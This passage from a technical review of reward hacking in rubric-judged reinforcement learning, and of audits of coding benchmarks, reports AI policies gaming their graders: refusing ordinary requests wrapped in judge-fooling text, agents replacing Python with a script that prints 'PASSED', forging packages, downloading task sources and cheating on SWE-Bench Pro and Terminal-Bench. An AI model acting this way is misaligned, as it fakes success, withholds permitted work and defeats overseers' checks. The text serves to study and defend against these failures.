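| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The wrong share may have risen because real improvement slowed, rather than because the policy gained wrong credit faster. For example, if the policy gains 39 wrong credits and 61 deserved ones early in training, then 39 wrong and 21 deserved later, the wrong share rises from 39% to 65%. Either way, most of what the policy learns late in training is to produce outputs that the judge wrongly rewards.

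HealthBench scores, which played no part in the training, showed the same difference. With the weak judge, the medical policy peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also gained more wrong credit over time when trained with the weak judge. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

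They sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly awarded credit by cause. In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated or missing as present. In the remaining 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

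This suggests splitting the criterion "names the drug and its main risk" into two, and replacing "discusses dosage" with "states that the dose must not exceed the limit". Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether such changes reduce wrong credit.

### When the rubric is wrong

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and the model it started from. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

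The judges without a rubric also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require statements to be true, or something to be absent, carried 8.6%. During training, responses came to meet more of the "contains" criteria (from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the others (from 51.6% to 49.6%). Responses also became longer and made more false claims. The researchers note that these are correlations, and they didn't retrain with a better-balanced rubric.

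The strong judge still helped. Compared with the weak one, it reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even with the strong judge, the trained policies were rated worse than the original model.

No people compared the responses without the rubric, and the panel may dislike long answers more than patients or doctors would. The rise in HealthBench scores doesn't settle this, because HealthBench's rubrics also put 76% of their weight on what a response contains. To settle it, experts would have to compare the responses without seeing any rubric.

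A developer can use the same two comparisons to tell grader error from a bad rubric. If a stronger judge using the same rubric rejects much of what the training judge credited, the problem is the training judge. If the stronger judge agrees with the training judge but experts working without the rubric prefer the older model, the problem is the rubric. A likely fix is to add criteria for false claims, irrelevant material and excessive length, though nobody can list every way a response can be bad.

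Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the meaning of a rubric's criteria lowered a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some criteria out lowered it much less. A developer should therefore check first for criteria that reward the opposite of what the experts wanted.

### When training also misleads the evaluation judge

A second judge doesn't help if the same outputs mislead both. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth. They trained smaller judges on those scores, trained policies with those judges, and then used the large model to grade the policies' outputs.

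Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the large model on a fixed set of responses (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened when a policy trained with them.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policy's score from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
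| The same, with rubrics from the large model | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Failed to reach high scores |
| 4 billion, reasoning first copied from the large model | 85.9 | Rose to very high scores |
| 8 billion, reasoning first copied from the large model | 89.3 | Rose to very high scores |

Agreement on the fixed set didn't predict the outcome. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but still led to reward hacking. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

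The policies trained with reasoning judges had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusals with text that misled the judge into approving them. The policies had seemed successful until the researchers read their outputs, and one policy used this pattern in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions several times to target the pattern, but it still gave the outputs high scores.

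The outputs also misled a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred an 8-billion-parameter policy to the baseline 89.6% of the time, which put the policy above several much larger models. Two policies trained from other starting models scored lower on this benchmark, so the trick didn't always work on the new judge.

The scores were probably high because a judge trained to copy the large model's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so a policy that exploits them scores well with both. This explanation fits the weaker results from judges that learned to reason without copying, but the researchers didn't isolate the cause. It gives developers a reason not to derive the training judge from the evaluation judge. Since GPT-4.1 also failed, choosing an unrelated judge isn't enough, and someone has to read the outputs.

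### Deciding when to stop

A second judge can limit the damage when it detects the problem. Yang and colleagues trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's responses to prompts from separate benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token, so using it to grade every training output would have been impractical.

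In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the training judge's and held-back judge's scores both rose until about step 240. The held-back judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the held-back score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Late in that run, every response reached the length limit. Huang and colleagues saw a similar divergence in mathematics after about 450 steps.

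The size of the gap between the two judges' scores means little by itself, because one judge may be stricter. A better warning sign is one score rising while the other falls, which a constant difference in strictness can't cause. This could also happen if the held-back judge became less accurate as the policy's style changed, which is another reason to have experts check some responses.

A developer might decide in advance to stop once the held-back score has gone 100 steps without a new high, and then restore the best checkpoint. In the medical run, that would mean stopping around step 340 and keeping the model from step 240. The best of many noisy scores is usually inflated, so the developer should rescore the chosen checkpoint on new prompts. A fixed limit on training steps is a useful backup in case the second judge misses the problem. DeepSeek limited preference rewards this way when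 it trained DeepSeek-R1.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and compute how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric. With π as the policy, *x* as the prompt, *C* as the rubric and *y* as a response of *T* tokens, the gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi(y \mid x, C)}{T}$$

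The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as what the policy writes without the rubric becomes more like what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's best score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. But because the gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, the developer probably can't use it to detect a bad rubric.

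### Making rewards harder to exploit

Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. A policy that has learned a shortcut for satisfying one criterion gets no reward for it whenever that criterion is left out. All the responses in a GRPO group must be graded on the same criteria so that their rewards are comparable. The final evaluation uses the full rubric.

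Suppose two responses each beat their group's average by 1 unit, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, the average advantage before standardization is 0.5 for both, but its standard deviation is 0.5 for the first response and only 0.16 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation for the method, not as proof of why it works.

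The table gives scores from the held-back judge. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Best checkpoint, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
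| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout improved the late score in most cases, by up to 7 points. But in every row, the best checkpoint without dropout scored higher than late training with it. A developer who can run regular checks with a second judge would gain more by stopping at the right time than by adding dropout. Dropout slows the decline, which is useful when checks are infrequent, and a developer can use both methods. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

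Rubrics often include the same requirement twice. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are missing only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so further improved late scores in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in a group did worse than no intervention, with a late medical score of 27.0%.

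Another option is to give a judge a checklist. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such a judge was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test of graders, but training with it produced better policies.

Developers can also search for a judge's weaknesses and train it to resist them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers found short pieces of text that made judges accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judges to reject them. During GRPO, the number of false positives, averaged over ten seeds, fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges across two data sets. But another search found new text that fooled the hardened judges 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of hardening isn't enough.

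A developer can test a detection method by planting a weakness in the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that adds known biases to a judge, along with an automated agent that looks for signs of exploitation. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer to find those less connected to the task. The auditing agent flagged all six runs. The researchers chose these biases themselves, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would catch an unanticipated exploit.

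## Getting partial verification where no exact verifier exists

Many tasks without an exact verifier have parts that a program can check, or closely resemble tasks that it can check. A developer can check those parts in every output, use a rule for the cases it handles well, check a small share of answers exactly, translate the task into a checkable form, or train on checkable tasks and hope the skill carries over. All five methods add outside information to the reward but leave errors that the program can't catch.

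### Checking part of every output

The developer lists the requirements for a good output, writes programs to check the ones that a program can check, and leaves the rest to a judge. For a research report, a program can confirm that every quotation appears in its source and that the columns of a table add up. A judge decides whether the argument makes sense.

If the developer adds the check's score to the judge's, a report with an invented quotation can still score well, as the response with the dangerous medical advice did under a weighted rubric. It's safer to penalize any report that fails the check, whatever score the judge gives it.

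In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write weather forecasts for the United States, using a gate that requires each agent to read the data before submitting a report. A program records whether the agent has read valid data on current conditions and on the forecast period. If the agent submits a report before reading both, the software rejects it and lets the agent continue. An agent that never reads the data gets a reward of −0.05, while any usable report that passes the gate gets at least −0.02.

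A judge scores the rest by comparing the report with one from the National Weather Service. It marks six criteria, then splits both reports into claims and labels each claim as supported, refuted or neutral, given the other report. Precision here is the number of supported claims divided by the number supported or refuted. In one sample report, the judge labeled four claims supported, one refuted and four neutral, so precision was 80% even though the official report supported fewer than half of the claims. A policy could add claims that the official report doesn't address without lowering its precision.

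The refuted claim was that the Southeast and much of the South would stay largely dry, but the official forecast warned of severe storms in the Southeast. The gate can establish that the agent looked at the data, but not that it understood them. Once every output in a group passes, the gate no longer affects the advantages, and the policy learns only from the judge. A program could also test claims about temperature against the data. Yu and colleagues mention an earlier project that rewarded temperature accuracy in this way. None of their main comparisons removes the gate, so we can't tell from them how much it helped.

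Smaller pieces aren't always easy to judge. When three meteorologists labeled the same 100 claims, each pair agreed on only 46% to 57% of them. The training judge matched the experts' majority label on 63%.

### Letting a rule decide first

When a task has reference answers but correct responses vary in form, the answers a rule accepts are usually correct, but so are many of those it rejects. The developer can keep the accepted answers and have a small model recheck only the rejected ones. *TinyV* (2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. Huang and colleagues' hybrid, which works the same way, added about four times as much time.

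Gupta and Joshi also point out that the small model's false-positive rate is unreported, and whether the recheck is worthwhile can depend on it. Suppose the rule accepts 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones. Of the answers the rule rejects, the model accepts 60% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are correct, the rule accepts 270 of them, and the model adds 18 correct answers and 35 wrong ones. Precision falls from 100% to 89%, and Youden's index rises only from 0.90 to 0.91. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers are correct, the model adds 3 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones, and precision falls to about 50%.

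Cai and colleagues found a way to use the small model's verdicts without rewarding individual answers on its word. At each training step, they send a random share *q* of the rule's rejections to the model, which they call an appeal. If the model overturns *m* of them, the rule has probably rejected about m/q correct answers. With *n* answers accepted by the rule, all assumed to be correct, the estimated false-negative rate is

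$$\hat\beta = \frac{m/q}{n + m/q}$$

Suppose the rule accepts 270 of 1,000 answers and the model rechecks 73 of the 730 rejected ones, a 10% sample. If the model overturns 3 rejections, the estimate is that the rule missed 30 of 300 correct answers, or 10%. The estimate averages over recent steps because a single step has so few overturned verdicts. The model's own false positives inflate the estimate. If the model also accepted 5% of the wrong answers it rechecked, the estimate would be about 19%.

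The training update then gives each accepted output a weight of $\hat\beta$ and each rejected output a weight of $\hat\beta - 1$. With a false-negative rate of 10%, these are +0.1 and −0.9. The rule accepts nine in ten correct outputs, so their average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The average weight for wrong outputs is −J. On average, the update therefore raises the probability of correct outputs indirectly, by making wrong ones less likely. The weights have to replace GRPO's advantages, because GRPO's standardization would cancel the correction if the developer adjusted the two reward values instead.

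Cai and colleagues tested this method, called forward correction, on four models. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Rule | Judge alone | Rule with appeals | Appeals with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
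| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule alone. Rewarding the overturned answers directly did worse than the rule on three of the four models. This is hard to reconcile with the gains from *TinyV*, since the appeals used the same small model. That model's false positives are one possible reason for the worse results.

The correction works fairly well even with a poor estimate of the false-negative rate. When the true rate was 20%, scores changed little for estimates between 10% and 30%. The correction also helped when the errors depended on the answer's format. In that test, uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average to 17.6%, below its untrained score, while corrected training raised it to 31.9%.

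The method fails when the reference answers are wrong, because the rule then accepts wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method didn't help with wrong labels drawn from the model's own errors, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. They also found no test of it against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

### Rewards with no outside check

A rule-based verifier needs a reference answer for every problem. Where there is none, some researchers have used the policy's own outputs as evidence. In majority-vote training, the policy answers a problem many times and the most common answer serves as the label. Self-certainty training rewards the outputs the policy is most confident about.

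Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards even when its labels are mostly wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 37% of the labels but 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training. Suppose a policy gives 20 answers, of which three share the same wrong answer, one is correct and 16 are other wrong answers. The vote rewards the three and rejects the rest, so 16 of the 20 rewards are right. But it rejects the only correct answer and accepts 3 of the 19 wrong ones, so J for this problem is 0 − 3/19, or about −0.16. Training on this problem therefore makes the policy worse, even though 80% of the rewards are right.

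When the majority is right, the vote works as well as an answer key, and training makes the policy more consistent. Training this way can produce large gains on small problem sets. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the model may have seen some of those problems before.

Longer training on large sets has produced poor results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which every reward derived from the model itself eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. In another study, the share of correct outputs fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Training on self-certainty remained stable for 150 steps in one experiment, as long as the model used to measure confidence was updated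 along with the policy, but collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

The damage can be hard to see in an average score. Across three models in another study, the models could no longer solve 21.6% of the problems after majority-vote training and newly solved only 0.7%, while the share solved in one attempt stayed level or rose.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong majorities cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics using true labels, all majority labels, and only the correct majority labels. With all majority labels, performance rose briefly and then fell sharply, but removing the wrong ones kept it stable. The labels became steadily less accurate before each collapse, because rewarding a wrong answer makes it more likely to win the next vote.

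### Checking a small share exactly

A little outside checking can break this loop. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used voting to choose a candidate answer and Lean to decide whether to reward it.

1. The policy produces a group of outputs, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and searches for a proof.
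3. If Lean accepts a proof, outputs with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
4. If the search finds no proof, a fallback reward penalizes the candidate and favors the more popular of the remaining answers.

Checking only the candidate takes one proof attempt per group instead of one per distinct answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the method matched training with true answers for three models. One model, for example, averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks with the Lean gate and 35.56 with true answers.

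The translation step makes the whole pipeline inexact. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. The close match with true answers suggests the policy didn't learn to exploit these errors, though a longer run might have given it more opportunity.

The fallback carries a different risk, which is that it can penalize correct outputs. Suppose five of eight outputs give the candidate answer, two agree on another and one stands alone. With the penalty strength set to 1, the five get −0.23 each, the two get +0.49 each and the last gets +0.18. The rewards add up to zero, and they differ enough for GRPO to learn from them. Penalizing the candidate makes sense if it is wrong. But the search can also fail on a correct candidate because the translation was poor or the proof was hard to find, and the fallback then penalizes five correct outputs. This would probably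 happen most in subjects that are hard to formalize.

An imprecise verifier can still improve on majority voting if its verdicts only change how much each vote counts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a tool-using verifier with a precision of 25% to 39%. Giving more weight to the votes it supported beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same verdicts to discard votes made the results worse.

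When no program can check even one answer, the developer can buy some labels from people. Wang and colleagues asked which problems to spend a limited budget on. They measured the value of a label as the distance between two lists of advantages for the same group, one computed from the true answer (*A*) and one from the majority answer (*Ã*):

$$s = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \tilde{A}_i)^2}$$

If the majority answer is right, the lists are identical and a label adds nothing. When four of eight outputs share a wrong answer, *s* is about 5.0 if two of the others are correct and 2.8 if none is. Labels are therefore most valuable for problems on which the policy sometimes finds the right answer but more often gives a particular wrong one.

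Labels chosen this way prevented collapse, while the same number chosen at random did not. That comparison used the true answers to decide which labels to buy, which a developer can't do. The practical version, CARE, trains two small classifiers on features such as response length and how the answers are distributed. One estimates whether the majority is right, and the other estimates *s* for the doubtful problems. CARE keeps the majority label where it seems reliable, buys labels for the most valuable doubtful problems and drops the rest.

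With labels for 20% of the samples, CARE did better than majority voting across several models and came much closer to the results of training with every label. But the classifiers it uses to catch wrong majority answers are learned graders, and they can accept a wrong answer. When they do, the policy trains on that answer, and CARE doesn't request the label that would expose the error.

### Translating the task into a checkable form

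A model can translate a written problem into a formal statement that a proof checker can verify. For the cookie problem from the first section, the statement would be that 4 × 24 ÷ 16 = 6. The risk is the specification gap described earlier. If the model translated "a dozen" as 10, Lean would correctly verify that 4 × 20 ÷ 16 = 5, and the policy would receive a reward for the wrong answer.

Another kind of translation replaces the question "is this answer right?" with "how likely is the reference answer, given this reasoning?" In a method called VeriFree, the policy writes out its reasoning *z* for a problem *x*, and the software then computes the probability that the policy would continue with the reference answer *a\**. That probability is the reward. It equals the average reward that exact matching would give if the policy wrote many answers after the same reasoning:

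$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*] = \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$$

The developer no longer needs a program to extract and compare answers, and the policy gets partial credit for reasoning that makes the right answer more likely. But the method still has the main weakness of exact matching, which is that it gives no credit for equivalent answers written differently. In the treasure-island problem, if the policy's reasoning led it to assign a probability of 0.80 to the reference 448/15625 and 0.15 to the equivalent 0.028672, it would be right 95% of the time but receive a reward of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly.

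RLPR, a related method, averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of multiplying them. If a three-token reference has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.08 and the average is 0.63. An unexpected word therefore lowers the score less, which makes longer references usable.

Gupta and Joshi report how often graders scored a correct response above a wrong one on general questions, judged against human labels. RLPR did so about 90% of the time, a verifier model 69% and a rule 61%. Probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. They also depend on the policy's own probabilities, so the grader changes as the policy trains. And they need a reference close to what a good response would contain, so they suit short factual answers much better than stories or advice.

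### Carrying skills over from checkable tasks

The remaining approach uses exact checking only on other tasks. A developer can train either a grader or the policy this way.

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade solutions to math problems. They sampled eight solutions to each problem, labeled them by their final answers, and dropped problems on which all eight were right or all eight were wrong. A language model then checked the remaining solutions forward, following each step from the problem to the answer, and backward, testing whether the answer met the problem's conditions. It ran Python code where useful. The researchers kept the checks that reached the right verdict and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 15,000 of them. They then trained it with GRPO on another 50,000 examples, rewarding correct verdicts.

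In the paper's test, the grader had to choose the best of 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. Its choices were right 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the same model before training. The paper highlights a 25.2-point lead over a reward model that scores whole solutions, but another such model in the same table scored 55.4%, which is only 23.6 points behind. The best process reward model scored 70.2% on MATH-500 but beat the new grader on easier school problems, 95.4% to 93.3%.

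The grader also did well outside mathematics. Its accuracy was 70.9% on programming problems, compared with 57.1% for the original model, and 66.0% on questions that require combining facts from several documents, compared with 40.0%. Both kinds of task have checkable answers, though, so the results don't establish that the grader could judge an essay. The final-answer labels may also have taught it to accept flawed reasoning that ends in the right number. Using both checks took about three times as many tokens and nearly three times as long as the original model's single pass.

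In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) trained the policy instead, one target problem at a time. They used programming problems but hid each target's tests from the method to simulate tasks with no verifier.

One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a short program related to the target problem and then a practice problem that the program solves. Running the program gives the expected outputs, so every practice problem has tests. A second copy, the solver, trains on these problems. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time. For a target problem about finding the largest common divisor of certain groups of numbers, one practice problem was to find the largest number that divides at least *K* items in a list.

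This needed no verifier for the target and raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points on problems that Qwen3-8B had sometimes solved. Most of the gain came within 10 steps. The gain was close to zero on problems that the original model solved in at most 10% of its attempts. The proposer comes from the same model, so it probably can't write useful lessons about something the model has barely learned. Yoshiyama and colleagues also warn that the proposer can drift toward problems that earn it rewards without helping with the target.

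### Transfer to open-ended tasks

The weather agents described above are a more direct test, because their final task has no single right answer. Yu and colleagues first trained some of the agents on questions that a program can grade, such as where and when a region's temperature peaks, and then trained them to write reports. The other agents trained only on the reports. Three language-model judges each marked the rubric and compared the claims, and the table gives the average of the six scores.

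| Model | Untrained | Reports only | Checkable questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.347 | 0.423 (+22%) | 0.438 (+26%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.506 | 0.558 (+10%) | 0.571 (+13%) |

Most of the improvement came from training on the reports. Training on checkable questions first added 0.015 and 0.013, differences small enough to be noise, since the researchers trained each version only once. The agents that began with checkable questions also had more training in total, so extra training on the reports might have helped just as much.

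The skill that carried over may have been a fairly narrow one, making tool requests that work. By the end of training, 21.5% of the smaller model's tool requests failed when it had trained only on reports, compared with 2.4% when it had started with checkable questions. Both stages require the agent to retrieve weather data, so practice in one should help in the other. But the 27-billion-parameter model gained about as much overall, even though fewer than 1% of its requests failed either way, so fewer tool errors can't be the whole explanation.

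Other evidence gives little reason to expect broad transfer. As noted earlier, rule-based training did little for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's writing or its answers to open-ended questions. Training on a checkable task can also damage other skills when the checker is faulty. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics rewards with uncorrected errors lowered a Llama model's score on general science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%.

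A developer who relies on transfer therefore needs to measure it on the open-ended task. For the weather agents, that would mean giving both versions the same amount of training, repeating the runs with several seeds, and having meteorologists compare whole reports without knowing which agent wrote them.

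## Grading finished outputs and reporting the score

When a developer grades outputs only to measure a model, grading errors can't spread as they do in reinforcement learning, because no policy learns from the grades. The errors still distort the score. A checker that rejects a random 10% of correct answers might slow training only slightly, but it lowers the score of a model that is right 60% of the time by 6 points. Errors that affect one model more than another can reverse their ranking.

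### Correcting a score for known errors

Let *t* be the share of a model's outputs that are correct and *s* the share that the grader accepts. As shown earlier, the two are related by

$$s = \alpha + Jt$$

Solving for *t* gives the corrected score, which is the observed score minus the false-positive rate, divided by Youden's index:

$$t = \frac{s-\alpha}{J}$$

Suppose a grader has a 15% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate, so J is 1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.80. If it accepts 60% of a model's outputs, the true success rate is (0.60 − 0.15)/0.80, or about 56%. As a check, 900 of 1,600 outputs would be correct at that rate. The grader would accept 855 of those and 105 of the 700 wrong ones, which makes 960, or 60%.

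The correction makes the score less certain. On 500 tasks, an observed 60% has a standard error of 2.2 points, and dividing by J raises that to 2.7. The error rates are also estimates, so if an audit leaves the false-positive rate between 10% and 20%, the corrected score could be anywhere from 59% to 53%. No correction can make a very poor grader's score useful. For the judge in Cai and colleagues' test, whose J was at most about 0.04, the standard error would be at least 55 points.

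If the error rates are the same for every model, the correction doesn't change the ranking. For example, observed scores of 60% and 52% become 56% and 46%, which widens the gap from 8 points to 10. A developer who only wants to know which model is better could then skip the correction.

### When models trigger different errors

The correction fails when models differ in how often they trigger the grader's errors. In this invented example, model A is better, but model B more often produces wrong outputs that the grader accepts.

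| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 58% | 52% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 25% |
| False-negative rate | 5% | 5% |
| Observed score | 57% | 61% |
| Corrected with the average rates (15% and 5%) | 53% | 58% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 58% | 52% |

Using the average error rates leaves the wrong model ahead. The developer has to audit a sample of each model's outputs separately.

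Real models can differ by more than this. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) measured how often models cheated on agent benchmarks. On the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, the rate was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, based on 49 cases. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it was 1.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The general rise in cheating ended with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers didn't standardize access to the internet or to the projects' edit histories, so some models may have had more opportunity to cheat. Still, a developer can't safely apply one model's error rates to its successor.

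### What audits of coding benchmarks found

Coding benchmarks show how hard it is to keep even programmatic grading accurate. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a later review of 138 of those 500 problems, which its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

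In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that was missing from the description. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs. Another 5.1% had other faults.

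OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems among the benchmark's 500. If those were the only faulty ones and no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models could pass the faulty tests, though, apparently because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description didn't call for, but the model's written reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. A model with the same programming skill that hadn't memorized those notes would probably have failed. The false-negative rate therefore depended on each model's training data, so applying the same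 correction to every model's score would not have accounted for this difference.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that a professional engineer had reviewed every problem, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the problem was solvable. A few months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

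In this second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

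### SWE-Bench Pro version 2

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, chose to repair it. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, announced the new version on September 22, 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642 (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026).

Those 480 tasks are 66% of the original benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but OpenAI counted broken tasks, while Dan and colleagues counted every task they edited individually or removed. For 223 of the repaired tasks, they changed only the files that control grading, for example so that the grader ran the relevant tests instead of the project's entire collection. They reworded another 15 without fixing any defect.

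The most common fault in the instructions was a missing requirement, which was corrected in 119 tasks. One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". All five systems shown for this task solved it once the instructions said to remove ".app", although no system had solved the original version. To check that a rewritten instruction was sufficient, an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to pass the hidden tests with code written from the new text.

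They also changed where grading takes place. The original software ran the tests in the same container (an isolated copy of the project and its tools) that the agent had just used. An agent could get full credit without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version copies only the agent's code changes into a fresh container and grades them there. This caught several agents that had forged software packages they couldn't download. Agents also can't reach the internet while they work. When they could, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the project that the task came from in 25 of its 642 runs.

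Scores on the new version range from 87.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 99.4% for Claude Opus 5. The 95% intervals of the top two systems overlap almost completely, so the benchmark can no longer rank them. A subset of 51 hard tasks separates some of the others. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the hard tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30, though the two are 2 points apart on the full set.

A score of 99.4% means that the patches passed the tests, but some may still be wrong. The engineers discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests but wrote almost no new tests, so any weak tests they missed are still in use. One of the audits looked for correct patches that the tests had rejected, but it used only runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it could have missed tests that reject correct approaches only other models take. The new setup also can't prevent models from remembering solutions they saw in training.

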